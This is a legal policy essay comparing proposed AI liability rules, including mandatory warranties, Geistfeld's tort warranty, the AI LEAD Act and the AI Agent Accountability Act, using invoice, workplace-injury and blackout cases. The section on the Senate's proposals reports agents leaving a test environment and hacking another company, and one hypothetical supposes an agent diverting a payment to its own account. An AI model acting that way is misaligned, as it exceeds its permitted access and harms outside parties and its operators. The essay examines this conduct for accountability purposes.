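Kim's *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents* has since proposed a more selective rule. A court would ask whether a term asserts the company's property rights or reduces rights that the other party already has. It would then identify the nature and cause of the harm. Terms that assert property rights would apply when the user is harmed, but the company would be strictly liable for harm to outsiders. Kim wants companies to be able to set codes of conduct for their products without using small print to escape liability.

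A disclaimer reduces the customer's existing rights, so under Kim's rule it presumably would not defeat the furniture maker's claim. However, a developer could rewrite its disclaimer as a code of conduct that forbids customers from letting the agent send payments no person has checked. The developer could then blame the furniture maker for breaking the rule. OpenAI's duty of oversight is already fairly close to this. Kim's proposal would work only if courts ignored rules that make the product useless for its advertised purpose.

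Kahana would go further and require developers to give warranties and remedies consistent with eight principles: accuracy, explainability, ethics, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security. In Stanford Law School's *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties*, Kahana contrasts the grand claims in AI marketing with warranty terms that show "zero confidence" in the product.

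A developer can measure accuracy and reliability, but two companies are unlikely to agree on a test for ethics or objectivity. Kahana also sets no minimum. A developer could comply with the letter of the rule by promising that its agent will get at least half of all payments right. If legislators required 99.9%, that might be too easy for typed invoices and impossible for handwritten ones.

A more practical version would require developers to publish a measured error rate for each use they advertise and bar them from disclaiming it. The furniture maker would also need a promise of repayment for individual errors, like the one in the draft warranty for the invoice agent.

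### Geistfeld's tort warranty

The law professor Mark Geistfeld is the reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. In July 2026 he argued that tort law already contains a warranty that sellers can't disclaim, although lawyers have largely forgotten it.

The argument starts with section 402A of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the main source of strict product liability in the United States. Most lawyers assume that its drafters were concerned with manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle. The *Restatement (Third)* therefore defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design, and so from what the manufacturer intended. It treats malfunctions the same way.

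That definition works for an airbag. The manufacturer intends the airbag to open when its sensors register certain physical triggers. If the airbag follows this specification and a passenger is still hurt, the passenger has to show that the design itself was defective.

AI developers often state their intentions as outcomes to avoid, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash then departs from the developer's intention, so it counts as a malfunction, and the developer is strictly liable however well it designed the system. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. A developer that never told its system to avoid crashes would not face this strict liability.

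The tax is heaviest on safety measures that help but often fail. Suppose machine-control agents with no rule about nearby workers would injure 100 people. One developer adds a rule that prevents 90 of the injuries and automatically pays for the other ten. A rival adds no rule and causes all 100, but each victim must prove that its design was defective. The rival pays less only if fewer than ten of them win, which is unlikely when a competitor's product shows that a safer design exists. But if the rule prevents only 30 injuries, the careful developer pays for 70, and the rival pays less if fewer than 70 of its victims win.

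Geistfeld, who builds on work by the legal scholar Michael Green, thinks section 402A originally enforced a "tort warranty" that a product would not malfunction in a way that frustrated consumers' expectations. Unlike a contract warranty, this one does not depend on privity or notice, and a seller can't disclaim it. Courts of the time wrote in these terms. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), quoted in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, California's Supreme Court held that a contractual limit on liability was "immaterial" to strict liability in tort.

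Under one proposed standard, a court would ask whether an AI system performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. People adequately warned of a system's inherent dangers don't expect it to be perfect, so an accident alone would not prove a malfunction. Developers could add safety measures without becoming liable every time one failed.

This test could help the electrician but not the furniture maker, because Geistfeld's tort warranty would keep the economic loss rule.

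### How far could warnings lower expectations?

If any warning were enough to escape liability, a developer could write "This agent may restart machines at dangerous moments" and owe nothing to anyone the agent injured. The tort warranty would then be as easy to avoid as the implied warranty of merchantability.

Under Geistfeld's wording, the warning must be adequate and the danger must be inherent. A danger is hardly inherent if a $50 sensor would remove it. But to decide whether a danger is inherent, a court must examine what else the developer could have done, which brings back some of the expensive inquiry that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

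An adequate warning should probably say how often the danger arises. Suppose the developer warns of one unsafe restart in a million, while the true rate is ten in a million. A factory that restarts its machines 10,000 times a year has about a 1% chance of an unsafe restart at the stated rate and about a 10% chance at the true one. One unsafe restart is therefore some evidence that the warning understated the rate, but not proof. Across 1,000 such factories, the stated rate would produce about ten unsafe restarts a year and the true rate about 100. To prove that the warning was wrong, the electrician would need the developer's records for all its customers.

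Developers would also have a reason to overstate the danger. If a developer warned of 20 unsafe restarts in a million, its agent could cause twice as many accidents as it does now without exceeding the expectations set by the warning. The main check on this is that a prominent warning about injured workers would reduce sales more than a disclaimer that nobody reads.

The electrician never saw any warning. If the court considers only what the buyer expected, the developer can reduce the electrician's protection by warning the buyer, the furniture maker, about the danger. If the court considers what people in general expect of a saw that someone has switched off for repair, the warning makes little difference. The second rule is better for outsiders because they had no chance to refuse the product.

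### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems. It would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*).

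The bill's definition of an express warranty is broader than the one in sales law. It covers any "material, positive statement", promise or description relating to the system, and any sample or model. The claimant must show that the system did not match the statement and that this caused the harm, but need not show that the statement was part of the basis of the bargain. An advertisement the furniture maker never saw might therefore count. Financial injury is a form of harm under the bill, so the economic loss rule would not block the claim.

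Section 201 would bar developers from including any contract term that waives a customer's rights, rules out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm the bill covers. Courts would not enforce such terms against deployers or consumers. The ban seems to cover arbitration clauses and class waivers as well as disclaimers. The word "unreasonably" leaves room for some caps, and courts would have to decide whether $30,000 is a reasonable limit for an agent that can send $80,000 in one payment.

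The furniture maker might still be unable to sue if it is incorporated. The bill refers to "harm to business or consumer" and includes corporations in its definition of a claimant, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals and government lawyers. A carpenter trading alone could therefore bring the claim. This looks like a drafting mistake that Congress could easily correct.

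The bill would not create an implied warranty, so a developer could still reduce its liability by promising less. Other provisions favor claimants. The four-year time limit would run from when claimants should have discovered the harm and its cause, whereas the limit in sales law normally runs from delivery. The bill also defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", which would make it hard for a developer to argue that a surprising action was not part of its product.

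Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. They would also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then seek repayment from the developer.

Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* calls the bill potentially unfair because it would cover harm from before its enactment. Liability for past conduct also can't make that conduct safer, although the prospect of it might make developers more careful while the bill is pending. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, other critics fear that the bill would slow innovation and that unclear liability would deter start-ups. Supporters reply that companies currently escape responsibility.

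Some courts are moving in the same direction without the bill. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal court treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The bill has not advanced beyond the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

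### The Senate's proposals after the agent hacks

In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that if OpenAI's employees had done the same, the reports about the incident would read like a criminal indictment.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is poorly suited to hacks by AI agents. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, but nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to hack anyone. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju replies that after several such incidents, a company can no longer say it didn't know its agents might hack someone.

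On October 1, 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law. Under the bill, as described in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent this. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking.

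The test for developers resembles negligence more than warranty, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing even if its agent broke into a hospital's computers. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm recommended a stricter rule for the worst cases, with strict liability for serious injuries and deaths from AI-related cyber incidents. Ohm also recommended giving consumers a right to sue under the hacking law.

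Republican opposition could stop any of these reforms. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of Hawley's Republican colleagues at the hearing stressed competition with China. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding".

A separate group of senators had been negotiating a duty of care for AI developers. Under their draft, the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A broadly worded override could weaken state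 liability rules that now help victims. The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That could help the electrician and perhaps the timber supplier, neither of whom has a contract with the developer.

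### One rule for AI, or several?

Fortnow and Kim want product liability to cover every AI system. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, think a single rule would usually be unworkable, whether it treated all AI as a product, as a service or as immune from liability. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a legislative scheme depending on the use and the harm. Sharkey's earlier paper, *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), put more weight on one body of law and took the regulation of medical products as a model, with courts and regulators learning from each other.

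Abraham and Sharkey also argue, against the common view, that courts can handle AI cases even when nobody can see how a model reached its decision. Most tort rules concern whether the company acted reasonably or whether a safer design was available, and a court can answer these questions without knowing the model's reasoning. The electrician's lawyer, for example, could show that a simple sensor would have kept the saw switched off.

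This approach is harder to apply to general-purpose agents. The same model might write a letter and later control a saw, so its developer would not know in advance which rule would apply. That uncertainty makes the liability harder to price and insure. The problem may be manageable if the rule depends on the task instead of the model, since the law already applies different rules to the same person when driving and when performing surgery.

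In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence as the basic rule but extending developers' duty of care to economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a person committing a serious wrong would. The furniture maker might then have a claim if the invoice agent had deliberately sent the $80,000 to an account the agent controlled. It probably would not have one for a misread account number, because a clerk who made the same honest mistake would not be committing a serious wrong.

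### The reforms in three cases

The table shows how each proposal would apply to the three cases, assuming that the furniture maker accepted the developer's standard terms and that victims can prove what happened.

| Rule | Misdirected $80,000 payment | Electrician's injury | $10 billion blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Developer pays $12,000 or nothing | Electrician must prove carelessness, or a defect if the agent counts as a product | Claims mainly for physical harm |
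| Fortnow and Kim | Up to $96,000 | Strict liability for a malfunction | Strict liability for a malfunction |
| Kim | Probably up to $96,000, unless the furniture maker broke a rule of use | Strict liability | Strict liability |
| Kahana | Depends on the accuracy and remedy promised | Little change | Little change |
| Geistfeld | No change | Developer pays if the agent was more dangerous than people expect | Same test, for physical harm |
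| AI LEAD Act | Full loss if the agent broke a promise and the company can sue | Developer pays for careless design, poor warnings or a dangerous defect | Same rules, with financial harm included |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | No change | No change | Civil and criminal liability if safeguards were inadequate |
| Abraham and Sharkey | Probably no change | Probably product liability | Perhaps a special scheme |

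The furniture maker would benefit most from the proposals that limit standard terms. The tort proposals would mainly help the electrician. A business with a purely financial loss could easily remain unprotected even if Congress passed a major AI liability law.

In the blackout, the developer can pay at most 5% of the harm under any of these rules. The AI LEAD Act would let some victims seek compensation from the deployer if the developer became insolvent, which gives deployers a reason to check the finances of the companies they buy from. Executives can be held criminally liable even when their company is bankrupt, and 葉 reports that Murphy wants those responsible to face prison. Unlike these measures, a power to block unsafe models would let the government act before anyone was harmed.

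### Price and small developers

Mandatory warranties would raise prices. In the earlier model of a million invoices a year, full liability costs the developer $3.3 million, or $3.30 per invoice. If the developer has neither liability nor a reputation to protect, its customers lose an average of $10 per invoice, so they would be $6.70 better off per invoice paying the extra $3.30 for the warranty.

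By contrast, for a product with 100,000 invoices a year, even full liability induces no spending on reliability. For niche products like this, a mandatory warranty is mostly compulsory insurance, because the price would rise by $10 per invoice and customers would get the same $10 back as compensation, minus the cost of lawyers and administration.

Testing is also harder for small developers to afford because its cost is largely fixed. Checking 30,000 test payments costs about $30,000. That is 10% of revenue for a developer with ten customers who each pay $30,000 for an agent, but 0.1% for a rival with 1,000 such customers. Strict rules could therefore help the largest companies dominate the market.

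Insurance can spread the cost of claims, but small developers may struggle to buy it, especially for failures of the underlying model. Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* criticises the standard argument for making AI companies strictly liable for all injuries they cause, which relies on their insurers to compensate victims.

An exemption for small developers would be a poor solution, because the furniture maker loses the same $80,000 no matter who built the agent. A large company could also sell risky products through small firms that have nothing to lose. It would be better to let small developers recover from the model developer when the model caused the error. Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act might help, since it would stop model developers from unreasonably limiting their liability to deployers.

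### Free and open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. A developer that gives its weights away has no sales revenue from them to pay claims, and it can't repair or switch off other people's copies. If a student published a small model and a factory used it to control a saw that injured an electrician, liability for the injury could ruin the student.

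The AI LEAD Act has no exemption for free models. A developer would avoid strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification only if it had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. That defence may be weak for open-weight models, because developers know that some users will remove safety restrictions. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say improve defences and transparency. Broad liability might discourage people from publishing such models even without a ban.

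The objection is much weaker when a business sells an agent built on free weights. The seller chose the model, decided what the agent could do and charged for it, so it can reasonably give the warranty. Under the AI LEAD Act, a US company that used a Chinese open-weight model might also be liable in place of a developer that American courts could not reach. This would give the company a reason to test the model or pay more for one whose developer shares the risk.

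### Careless deployers

Full compensation gives deployers less reason to be careful, and the AI LEAD Act handles this problem poorly. It has no express rule that reduces compensation when claimants were careless, and it makes deployers liable only when they substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system, or when the developer cannot pay.

Suppose the furniture maker had seen the agent restart the saw unexpectedly twice before and done nothing. If the electrician sued under the bill and the developer was solvent and in court, the judge would have to dismiss the furniture maker from that claim at its request. The electrician could probably still sue the furniture maker for negligence under state law, because the bill replaces only state laws that conflict with it. But under the bill alone, the developer would pay for an accident that its customer could have prevented by unplugging the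 saw.

Fortnow and Kim's proposal avoids much of this problem because it restores the default rules of sales law, including the rule on preventable losses. Other mandatory warranties could include the same rule.
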